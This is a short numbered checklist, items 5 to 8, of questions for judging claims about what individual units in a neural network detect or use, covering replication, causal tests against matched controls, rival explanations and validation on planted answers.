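5. Does the result recur in retrained copies of the network, and is it weaker or absent in untrained ones?
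6. If the claim is about what the network uses, did the researchers change the unit's activity and compare the effect with that of matched control units?
7. Did they run a test in which the main rival explanation predicts a different outcome, such as a logo without a dog?
8. Has the method found planted answers in a similar network, and does it report nothing when there is nothing to find?
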